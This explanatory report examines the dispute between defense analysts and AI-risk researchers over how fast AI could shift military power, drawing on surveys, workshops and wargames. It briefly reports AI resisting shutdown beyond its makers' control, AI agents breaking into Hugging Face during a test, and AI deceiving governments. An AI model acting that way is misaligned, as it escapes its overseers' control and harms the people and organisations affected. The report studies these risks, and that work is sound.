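# Why defense analysts and AI-risk researchers disagree on how fast AI will transform military power

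## The two positions and the terms of the dispute

Armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in drone footage and, in Ukraine, to steer drones through the last few hundred meters of an attack, where jamming can cut the operator's signal. Few who study the subject doubt that such uses will multiply. The dispute is over pace and scale. Many defense analysts hold a view this report calls gradualism, that AI will change the military balance over many years, at the speed at which armies adopt new equipment and factories produce it. Many researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI hold what this report calls the abrupt-change view. They think AI could overturn the balance within months or a few years, because the first state to build AI well beyond human ability might be able to defeat any rival.

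Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known statement of the abrupt-change view. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he imagines that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, would provide billions of automated scientists and engineers to invent weapons day and night. He argues that they would compress a century of military technology into less than a decade, so "a lead of a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. He finds it plausible that a lead of only months would be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

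In a 2025 interview for the podcast ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider raised a similar argument with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Schneider described AI executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expect war to change permanently once one nation has artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across nearly all cognitive work. Horowitz questioned two assumptions behind this view. The first is that AGI is binary, so a state's capabilities jump as soon as it reaches AGI. The second is that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption, and he thinks the history of military innovation is evidence against this. He worries that American companies will lead the world in breakthroughs while Washington's bureaucracy and budgeting slow their use, and that China will get there later but adopt faster.

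The second objection is more serious for Aschenbrenner than the first. He could accept the first and keep his conclusion, because continuous progress can still be fast enough to give a state with a two-year lead a large advantage. Accepting the second would undermine his conclusion, because if a military needs fifteen years to absorb what its laboratories invent, a three-year laboratory lead may disappear before it affects the armed forces. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the adoption lag, the time between a capability existing and armed forces using it effectively at scale.

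### Who holds which view

In this dispute, a defense analyst is someone who studies war, strategy and military organizations and approaches AI as one technology among many. Horowitz is the leading gradualist. He served in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024 and now directs Perry World House, a global affairs center at his university, according to the host of *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast about his latest article on AI and strategic stability. His colleague Alex Weisiger, who is more open than most about the limits of the field, writes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that he cannot judge how likely AGI is, and asks only what it would do for an army that had it. He concludes that the advantages would be real but uncertain and easy to overstate. The Center for a New American Security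 (CNAS), a Washington think tank, publishes work that takes a similar approach.

AI-risk researchers start by asking how capable AI may become, how fast, and what could go wrong. They include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They do not all expect the same outcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first state to build superintelligence controls it and overpowers everyone else, from an "extinction doctrine", in which nobody controls it and humanity loses. Adherents of both largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but disagree about who, if anyone, will control it. Most gradualists fit the paper's third category, the "replacement doctrine",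 whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor the military means to prevail over all others.

Some people belong to both camps. Jim Mitre spent over a decade in the Department of Defense, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), and now leads a division of the research organization RAND that studies catastrophic risks, including AGI. Sean Lavelle, a Navy officer who founded the service's first all-active-duty software team, argued in 2025 for the Modern War Institute at West Point that AGI could shorten the pace of military innovation from decades to weeks. He spent most of the article on the laboratories, test ranges and assembly lines that would slow it down. His timetable comes from the AI companies, while he draws on military procurement to identify the obstacles.

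Other people with defense backgrounds go further toward the abrupt-change view. Ben Zweibelson, writing in a Marine Corps University journal, expects AGI within a decade or sooner. His *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for a new philosophy of war, both to win the race to AGI and to avert the existential risks that would remain for the winner. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on the Pentagon's readiness, Mark Beall warns that AGI could bring a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, is harder to place. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he agrees with the gradualists that the national security establishment adapts slowly, but he treats this as a reason for urgency now. Most of the 111 security practitioners and experts surveyed in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and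 colleagues, 2026) expect AGI-like systems by 2032.

### How the two literatures met

For some years the two groups addressed different questions. Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage". In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz cited him as describing the far end of a continuum, then set that end aside. He expected the military effects of the next two decades to come from narrow AI, which is built for single tasks, and experts disagreed about whether AGI was coming soon or was hundreds of years off. His choice was defensible in 2018, when the surveys he cited gave only even odds that AI would write a best-selling book by 2049. By 2024 Aschenbrenner was presenting superintelligence as a matter of national security, and in February 2025 Mitre and his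 RAND colleague Joel Predd responded with a paper that used the language of defense planning to describe the problems AGI would pose. In September 2025 Perry World House and RAND brought the two groups together in one volume, which Mitre, Horowitz, Predd and two colleagues edited. In August 2026 CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, in which Jacob Stokes stipulates that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers what follows.

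Mitre and Predd's list of five problems became a common reference point, and Mitre (2025) presented it to a Senate subcommittee that March in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The first problem is a "wonder weapon", a sudden capability that confers a large first-mover advantage, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot launch one in return. The second is a systemic shift in national power as militaries adopt AGI at scale, which could alter the contest between hiding and finding, precision and mass, or centralized and decentralized command. The third is that AGI might help nonexperts make dangerous weapons, though Mitre adds that knowing how to build one is not the same as building it. The fourth is that AGI might act as an independent agent, beyond its makers' control and with reasons to resist being switched off. The fifth is the race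 to AGI itself, since a state that misjudges how close its rival has come might arm or attack as a result.

The first two of these correspond to the abrupt-change view and gradualism, and Mitre asks planners to prepare for both. He leans slightly toward gradualism. Under the second problem, he writes that the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more than being first to the breakthrough, citing Horowitz's 2010 book on how military innovations spread. RAND has since pursued the second problem in a report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) on how AI might shift the balance in four contests, including the one between cyber offense and cyber defense.

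### What the terms cover

Writers define AGI differently. Stokes defines it as AI that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Mitre's definition includes both "human-level or superhuman-level" intelligence, so some of his claims about AGI are ones another author would make only about superintelligence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) let each contributor choose a definition, and most settled on a system that performs valuable or important tasks at or beyond human level, across a general range and with some autonomy. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a CNAS commentary published in The Dispatch, says that no one knows how to define AGI.

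The disagreement causes confusion because Aschenbrenner's military claims concern superintelligence, while much of the skeptical literature concerns AGI. A reader can consistently accept both that human-level AI would change war slowly and that vastly superhuman AI would change it fast. It then matters how long the world would spend between the two. Most of these definitions also leave out physical abilities. Lavelle describes AGI as able to do anything a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection, which leaves open whether it could also build a missile.

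"Decisive strategic advantage" is a broader idea than decisive military advantage. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the former as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination", and adds that the standard changes over time, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Decisive military advantage is a lead large enough to defeat or disarm any rival, including nuclear powers, with acceptable losses. A state could have that lead and still be unable to dominate the world. Weisiger points out that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to remake Afghanistan and Iraq.

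Gradualists also rely on the concept of a general-purpose technology, which has uses across the whole economy and whose benefits depend on many later inventions and reorganizations. Horowitz put AI in this class in 2018, alongside electricity and the internal combustion engine. He drew on his adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much it disrupts the organizations that adopt it. For example, Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a source of spotter planes for battleships, and it lost its lead to the Japanese and American navies, which turned the carrier into a mobile airfield.

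### The abrupt-change argument in six premises

Few authors set the argument out in full. Assembled from Aschenbrenner's essay and from Amadori and colleagues' account of the dominance doctrine, it comes to this:

1. AGI arrives soon.
2. AGI greatly speeds up research, first on AI itself and then on weapons.
3. The leading state keeps its lead for long enough to use it.
4. That lead becomes usable force, either through software alone or through mass production.
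5. The leading state's own institutions do not block the conversion.
6. Rivals' nuclear deterrents fail.

Together, the six premises imply that the leader soon holds a decisive military advantage. The first concerns only timing, so someone who expects AGI in 2060 may believe all the others. The fourth can be satisfied by either of two routes. The sixth matters only against rivals with nuclear weapons, though in practice those are the rivals people have in mind. The argument needs all six premises to hold, which can be unlikely even if each one is likely. If each has a probability of 80 percent and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 26 percent (0.8⁶). An abrupt-change theorist can fairly reply that the premises are not independent. AI good enough to compress decades of weapons research would presumably also help with building factories and finding submarines, so anyone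 who accepts the second premise in a strong form should raise their estimate of several others.

The camps have moved closer on the first premise. Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and Miles Brundage, in the 2025 volume, forecasts AI able to do most economically valuable computer tasks by the same year. Weisiger and Stokes assume AGI for the sake of argument. Horowitz objects less to the date than to setting one at all. He told Schneider that people could still be arguing fifteen years from now over whether AGI had arrived. He also accepts much of the second premise. He agrees that ten thousand tireless Einsteins would produce breakthroughs, perhaps in batteries, stealth materials or submarine detection, but says nobody can predict which ones will come or when.

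Both sides worry about the third premise. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the dominance doctrine expect automated AI research to widen any gap, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI from the commercial sector would spread quickly and erode first-mover advantages, but he allowed that military AI with no civilian counterpart might spread more slowly. Aschenbrenner fears a similar loss of advantage for a different reason. He thinks China could steal the leading American models, so in his view the United States has yet to secure a durable lead.

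Defense analysts challenge the last three premises most strongly. Aschenbrenner describes both routes to usable force: superhuman hacking that cripples an enemy's military, and robot factories that produce billions of drones. Weisiger replies that no cyberattack can reliably cross an air gap, the physical separation of a system from outside networks, and that an army fighting a peer would use up its drones about as fast as it could replace them. On institutions, Horowitz doubts that Washington will adopt what American firms invent, and Stokes argues that turning AGI into dominance would not be automatic and might sometimes be unworkable. Aschenbrenner admits that unknown frictions could slow progress, but thinks a decisive advantage would not require godlike advances. He also expects superintelligence to find and destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal before the rival can fire it. The political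 scientist James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, disagrees because an attacker could never rehearse such a strike under real conditions and a defender has decoys and other countermeasures.

Governments may act on these premises whether or not they are true. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) summarizes a game-theoretic paper with two cases. If AI brings gradual benefits, the trailing state loses more by fighting than by staying behind, so it has little reason to attack. If AI brings an abrupt and decisive advantage, the trailing state must attack while it still can or accept permanent inferiority. Horowitz thinks such an attack is very unlikely, because its planners would need to be almost certain that the race ends at AGI, that coming second is worthless, and that they know what to hit and when. Karl Mueller of RAND is less reassured. In his chapter of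 the 2025 volume, he argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and a leader can believe that AGI makes a disarming strike possible even if it does not.

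## What surveys, workshops and wargames have found

If stability depends partly on what leaders believe about AGI, their advisers' beliefs matter too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conducted a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, on what national security practitioners expect from advanced AI. They knew of no earlier public data on this question. They sent 350 invitations and collected 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Their funding came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

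### Who answered the IST survey

Eighty-seven percent of the respondents had worked for the United States government, for a median of ten years, and 47 percent of those had served in the Department of Defense. The group included retired generals and former under secretaries. Bridget Williams, a co-author of the survey who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, said her institute had found this group very difficult to reach (quoted in Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

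The team recruited respondents through its professional networks and then through participants' suggestions, so they were not a random sample of the security establishment. Fifty-five percent named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, against 35 percent for defense, command and control, and weapons. Ninety-three percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Defense specialists who dismiss AGI as marketing were unlikely to be invited, and any who were had little reason to give up as much as 50 minutes for $150. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The survey best represents American security officials and experts who already work on AI, a group that overlaps only partly with the defense analysts who write the gradualist literature.

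The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. It opened soon after Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos model, and people who answered in July had seen more than those who answered in early May. It closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, so no answers were reactions to that incident.

### Early dates, slow institutions

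Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AGI arriving. The median 50 percent year was 2032, and 80 percent of respondents put theirs at 2035 or earlier. That 80 percent is a share of respondents, not the group's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035. Some respondents seem to have found the format confusing. Seventeen gave years out of order, such as a 90 percent year before their 50 percent year, and the authors kept only their central estimates.

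The median forecast for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, and the median gap between the two was five years. Twenty respondents said this step would never happen. Any of them may still expect AGI in 2030, but their dissent matters because someone who thinks AI will stop at human level has no reason to accept Aschenbrenner's military claims.

It is harder to tell how soon the rest expect superintelligence to follow AGI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 81 percent expect it within ten years of AGI, but it is unclear whether that figure includes the twenty, who make up 18 percent of the full sample. If it does, almost everyone who expects superintelligence at all expects it within a decade of AGI. If it doesn't, only about two-thirds of the full sample expect it that soon.

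The respondents were much less sure about how AI would affect war, even though four in five expected AGI within nine years. Asked how AI will reshape conflict, 32 percent said they did not know, 23 percent expected new great-power conflict, 19 percent expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15 percent expected no significant change. The answer options describe kinds of conflict but do not cover how quickly the balance of power would shift or whether one side could win outright, so someone who expects gradual change and someone who expects abrupt change could both have chosen "great-power conflict".

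The questions about benefits are a little more relevant to the dispute. Asked which national security functions could gain most from AI, 78 percent of respondents picked cybersecurity and defense capabilities, and 73 percent picked intelligence analysis and early warning. Only 34 percent picked scientific and military innovation, which the abrupt-change argument relies on heavily. Perhaps respondents had the AI of 2026 in mind, in which case we can learn little about AGI from the ranking. But if they were thinking of the 2030s, most of them do not see automated weapons research as AI's main contribution. They also expected physical applications to take a while. Fifty-seven percent thought the benefits of combining AI with robotics would come within ten years, compared with the 80 percent who expected AGI by 2035.

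Many of the survey's written answers combine the two positions. When asked what the security community fails to understand about AI, respondents most often named speed. They said colleagues underestimate how fast capabilities compound and assume they have time to plan. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others thought the community errs in both directions. One said leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near term but underestimate how hard it is to fit language models into military equipment.

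Asked what would help or hinder the military's own use of AI, respondents mostly talked about people, data and procurement:

- Talent came up most often. The armed forces need staff who understand what AI can and cannot do, and government has too few of them. Several respondents added that without its own experts the government has to take vendors' claims on trust.
- Data was the main technical obstacle. Military data sits in separate systems, often at different levels of classification, and many of those systems cannot exchange it. One respondent thought success would depend less on talent, computing power or doctrine than on data architecture.
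- About a quarter of the answers on obstacles blamed slow and outdated procurement. Many went further and blamed a culture with almost no tolerance for failed programs.

Much of this matches Horowitz's views. One respondent restated the core of his adoption argument, that the military that learns fastest will beat the others "even if the AI itself is slightly worse". So a person can expect AGI in 2032 and still think that the Pentagon will take far longer to use it well. The length of that delay would separate a gradualist from a believer in abrupt change, but the survey's timeline questions cover only when the technology will arrive. The complaints about procurement don't settle the matter either, because some respondents may expect bureaucracy to delay the United States by two years and others by twenty.

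Respondents worried about AI but did not expect it to end the world. The median respondent put a 33 percent probability on AI operating outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said at the survey's launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, but the median does not support that description. The survey's most quoted result, that 61 percent rate the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable, also calls for caution. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61 percent is about 34 people.

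Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that there would be reliable warning before an AGI-like system appeared, and the same share were skeptical. Warning matters to Mitre's "wonder weapon" problem because a rival's sudden advantage is more dangerous when it is unexpected. Fifty-four percent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk. When respondents were offered four combinations of generality and autonomy, only 10 percent would give priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies mean by AGI.

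Smaller groups answered optional questions in their own fields. Of the 42 who took the cyber section, 57 percent expected AI to tilt the balance toward attackers, and 88 percent expected it to improve defense significantly. Both can be true if attackers improve faster. Another 42 took the nuclear section, where 76 percent expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability. In their written answers, these respondents feared a deliberate strike less than an accident, such as a false AI-generated warning that hurries leaders into launching. Of the 25 who answered on biological weapons, many insisted that designing a pathogen is much easier than growing, storing and spreading it, which is the same argument gradualists make about weapons in general.

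### Three surveys with three definitions of AGI

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the study of existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees when they expected AGI. Fifty-nine agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. These people are much closer to the abrupt-change camp than the IST's respondents, and their median year for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033, compared with the IST survey's 2032. Seventy-three percent put that year at 2035 or earlier.

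The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that includes economists, people who work on AI policy, and "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The panel's forecasts are much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert sees an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050.

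| Survey | Respondents | What counts as AGI | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 U.S. security practitioners and experts | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Summit on Existential Security | 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety | AI able to automate over 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
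| *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* | The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | A commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor | 2050, if before 2100 |

The panel's median date for AGI is later than 2050, because that figure applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. The panel puts the chance of that at 80 percent, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the odds become even between those two dates. The panel also requires a majority of its members to agree that AGI exists. If people are still arguing about this fifteen years from now, as Horowitz predicts they could be, that would delay the date even if the technology came early.

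Definitions account for some of the difference between the surveys but probably not all of it. The IST's definition is the loosest, since it sets no test or price and doesn't require that anyone can buy the system. The summit's definition includes physical jobs, and several attendees said this made their estimates later. One would have subtracted one to three years if the question had covered only computer work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work, which should make AGI easier to reach, but it requires excellence in every remaining occupation. Someone who expects AI to automate most office work in 2033 and to master the last few professions much later could give both the summit's answer and a date near the panel's. But probably few people hold exactly that view, and 17 years is a large gap for wording alone to explain.

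The security practitioners' dates are a year earlier than those of the AI-risk leaders at the summit, and much further from those of the broader expert panel. The two communities seem to be divided by how badly they expect things to go, not by timelines. The summit's median estimate of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, while most of the IST's respondents put AI-driven extinction within the next 50 years below 1 percent. The questions again differ, and disempowerment is a much wider category than extinction. One summit attendee put extinction alone below 10 percent and still saw a significant chance of disempowerment. But the gap between the estimates is large, and it concerns what happens after AGI arrives.

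The agreement on dates among the IST's respondents may not extend to everyone it invited. About 89 respondents, or 80 percent, expected AGI by 2035. If all 239 people who were invited but did not complete the survey expected it later or never, the share would drop to about 25 percent. That extreme case is very unlikely, since busy officials ignore surveys for many reasons, but with a response rate of 32 percent, nonresponse could still have skewed the result considerably. The 350 people invited were also people whom the institute, which works on AI risk, happened to know.

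The respondents' own comments also suggest that the survey may not represent the wider security community. Nearly all of those who wrote about that community thought it underestimates the pace of AI. If they are right, the typical official expects slower progress than the typical respondent, and the profession as a whole would give a later median date than the survey's 2032. The summit's sample of the other side was also skewed, because its organizers invited people who had already decided that existential risk deserved their time. The two samples may agree on dates because both consist of people who chose to work on AI.

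A substantial number of experienced American security officials expect AGI in the early 2030s, so not everyone in the profession rejects early dates. A gradualist who wants to represent these officials needs to explain why AI would transform military power slowly even if AGI arrives early.

### What three workshops discussed

Workshops reveal more than surveys about the reasons for people's views, but it is harder to tell how many participants held each view. The earliest of the three was held on January 17 and 18, 2024, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 50 people attended from policy, the military, universities, laboratories and think tanks in the United States and allied countries. The first panel asked how good a guide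 the last decade is to the next, and which milestones anyone could predict.

Participants agreed that the preceding few years had been exceptional but disagreed over whether the pace could last into the early 2030s. The doubters pointed to the cost of computing power and energy, the physical limits on shrinking chips, and the shortage of skilled people. They also left open whether costs would fall enough for many actors to compete. The panelists expected a few nations and companies to keep control of the most advanced AI, but added that owning the best model does not guarantee a permanent lead, because openly available models let others follow quickly. Another panel thought smaller powers could benefit from moving second, and cited Iran's drone exports and Turkey's drone industry. These views matter for the third premise, that the leader keeps its lead long enough to use it.

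The Livermore summary also shows how quickly a judgment about adoption can go out of date. It called naming immediate uses for large language models in national security missions premature, and expected errors and security flaws to prevent the government from integrating them. By June 2026, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note, a presidential memorandum had directed the Pentagon to speed up the delivery of the most advanced models to soldiers and intelligence analysts. That order doesn't mean the models will be used well, and many of the survey's respondents still called such models unreliable. Even so, the official position went from holding off on the models to speeding up their delivery in under two and a half years, which is quick for defense procurement.

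On March 26, 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a workshop hosted by the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) that the organizers built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are near the frontier. Participants then considered what each of the five scenarios, all set in 2030, would mean for security.

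In the mildest of the five scenarios, AI barely improves. In the second, it falls short of AGI but is powerful enough to make society fragile. The other three involve superintelligence. In the third, two or more rivals control it, which raises the danger of extremely fast, AI-driven war. In the fourth, which is the dominance doctrine in scenario form, a single actor controls it, which raises the danger of global tyranny. In the fifth, nobody controls it.

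The organizers chose scenarios that brought out neglected risks, and asked participants to consider what would follow from each one, regardless of which was most likely. The report's main finding, that governments must prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years, is therefore not a forecast by 30 Canadian experts. The background paper that participants received beforehand had already raised the possibility. Participants also favored different responses. Some of their recommendations would promote the adoption of reliable AI, some would keep AI out of decisions such as launching nuclear missiles, and one would prevent anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable.

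Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even if AI stopped improving in 2026, the world would probably still go through an unprecedented transformation as people put existing systems to use. In this mildest scenario, the pace of change would depend on adoption, much as electricity took time to change how businesses worked, which should appeal to gradualists.

The largest of the three meetings, held in the United States Capitol on September 18, 2025, explicitly addressed AGI. It brought together about 80 people from government, national security institutions, universities, industry and civil society, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). Participants included two members of Congress and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Future of Life Institute was also a partner in this meeting. Participants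 discussed how AGI might emerge, how it would affect security and competition with China, and which preparations would be worth making whatever happened.

Participants could not agree on what AGI is. One speaker described it as millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another emphasized deception, and imagined systems that constantly feed governments and militaries false information. A third wanted to reserve the term for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. These definitions imply different military effects. The first would mainly increase a state's capacity for technical work, the second would make it harder for its opponents to know what is happening on the battlefield, and the third describes the start of an intelligence explosion. Two participants could therefore agree that AGI would be dangerous while thinking of quite different dangers.

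Participants also disagreed about timelines. Some considered any single date a poor basis for policy because earlier forecasts had been unreliable, while others replied that expert forecasts had kept getting shorter. The report gives a range of opinion from AGI within the decade to AGI in ten or twenty years, but it draws this range partly from public statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI critic Gary Marcus, so it does not show how many participants held each view.

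On the military balance, the discussion leaned toward gradualism. Speakers expected the relevant abilities to emerge unevenly and piecemeal, with early adopters accumulating advantages in research, decision-making and operations. An early adopter would therefore be the likely winner, even if someone else made the breakthrough. Speakers also warned against treating competition with China as a simple race to AGI, because China's "AI Plus" strategy gives more weight to spreading AI through existing industries. Several nonetheless thought that even partial advances in reasoning could have outsized effects, including novel weapons, so uneven progress need not be slow.

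### What players do when AGI is already on the table

Unlike workshops, wargames require participants to make decisions and deal with the consequences. In 2025, RAND began publishing findings from exercises set on "the day after" AGI. Players act as the president's senior national security advisers in a crisis involving very advanced AI. In one exercise, they face a destructive cyberattack and must work out whether a rival state, a terrorist group or an AI beyond anyone's control is responsible. The right response depends heavily on the answer, since retaliating against China for a rogue AI's attack could start a war.

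Intelligence Rising, developed by Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox, is a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and leading AI companies. Over several rounds, the teams invest in research, adopt policies and negotiate while AI advances from roughly present-day abilities toward systems that could transform society. In 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reported on 43 games played over four years. Races between teams tended to destabilize the game, and players often reached international agreements that then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a lead is less useful if a rival can steal the technology behind it.

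The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs a tabletop exercise that starts near the point where AI can automate AI research. Players take roles such as the American president, the Chinese leadership, the head of a leading AI company and the AIs themselves. The group ran about 25 of these exercises while preparing *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years of publication. Because the exercises helped shape the scenario, agreement between the two is not independent evidence for either.

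None of these games can show how soon AGI will come, because the designers decide that in advance. They also cannot show how decisive it would be, because when a team uses advanced AI to attack an enemy's missiles, the facilitator's judgment or a prewritten rule determines whether the attack works. If a game's rules let AGI speed up military research tenfold, for example, a team with a six-month lead gets five years' worth of ordinary research before its rival catches up, and will probably win. If the rules let AGI only double the speed, the same lead is worth one year. Play would look very different in the two games, but neither would be evidence about which speedup is right.

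Running a game 43 times shows how people behave under the designers' assumptions, but it does not test those assumptions, which are the part in dispute. Better data would help designers choose them, but Buchanan and colleagues report that participants at Livermore saw getting such data as a problem in its own right. The usual measures of AI competition, such as spending, patents and published articles, can mislead about who is ahead, which hampers wargaming and other methods of comparing rivals.

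Games are better evidence about people. If experienced officials often strike first when they believe a rival is about to reach superintelligence, even falsely, that would bear directly on Mueller's worry that leaders might act on an exaggerated view of AGI. It would also test Horowitz's claim that such an attack is very unlikely, though only weakly, because players know that nobody will die. Games probably understate the obstacles relevant to the fifth premise, that a state's institutions do not block it from turning AI into military force. A player can order the Pentagon to adopt a new system in one sentence, while the budget fights, test programs and retraining that would take years in reality usually take a few minutes in a game or are left out.

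None of these surveys, workshops and games asked both communities the same questions about how fast AI will change military power. The IST asked practitioners about forms of conflict, and the summit asked AI-risk leaders about AGI, existential risk and where to spend resources. A direct comparison would require asking both groups how many years would pass between the first AGI and its effective use by an army, and how likely a state with a two-year lead would be to disarm a nuclear rival. Adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree look for the questions that separate them, could be used here, as forecasters have already done for AI and extinction.

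## AI as a tool that armies adopt or as an actor in its own right

Most gradualists assume that AGI is a tool people use, and the question of how many years an army would need to use it well rests on that assumption. Many AI-risk researchers instead picture AI systems doing the work themselves, like an enormous new staff, and possibly pursuing aims nobody gave them. Much of the disagreement about speed follows from this difference, because equipment and staff spread through an organization in different ways.

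### The enabling-technology view

Horowitz also calls general-purpose technologies "enabling" technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he describes AI as "the ultimate enabler", because armed forces could use it in missiles, in the sensors that find targets and in the offices that order replacements. In this view, AI improves things that armed forces already do, and the effect depends on how people use it.

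Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist, sorted the military uses of AI into three functions when he and Horowitz spoke to Schneider. Insight is intelligence work, such as finding Russian tanks in satellite images. Autonomy means a vehicle or weapon can navigate or act with little or no human supervision. Decision support helps commanders organize and synchronize operations, for example by combining phone records, radio signals and radar images into one picture, so that they can act faster than the enemy. Joshi would look for transformative effects in decision support, which he thinks hardly anyone outside the profession understands. Horowitz listed nearly the same functions in 2018.

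Horowitz illustrates the second part of the view with the machine gun, which had two effects that nobody could have predicted from its rate of fire alone. It helped an army attack when only that army had it, but once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the fullest civilian version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that its effects will take decades. Their category of "normal" technology includes ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish three stages of progress, which are the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption, when people change how they work. Progress in methods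 can be sudden without speeding up the later stages much.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence from civilian uses of AI. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute this to safety concerns, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation in which it will be used. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. They also cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

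"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Anyone who uses its argument to predict gradual military adoption therefore has to show that the argument also applies to armies. It may apply in peacetime, when a failed weapon test can end a program. But a country losing a war has much less reason to wait for reliable software than a hospital does.

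### AI as a workforce

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence built for a narrow set of problems might be a tool, but he expected a general one to be capable of independent initiative. He also thought the last step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days.

Later writers put more weight on how many AIs could work at once. Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The figure rests on his forecast, reported by Fortune (2026), that a single computer cluster will by then be able to run millions of copies of an AI, each working at superhuman speed. Zweibelson argues similarly in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*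 that if an AI could write one competitive doctoral dissertation in a month, 1,000 copies could write 1,000, and some of the results would improve the AI.

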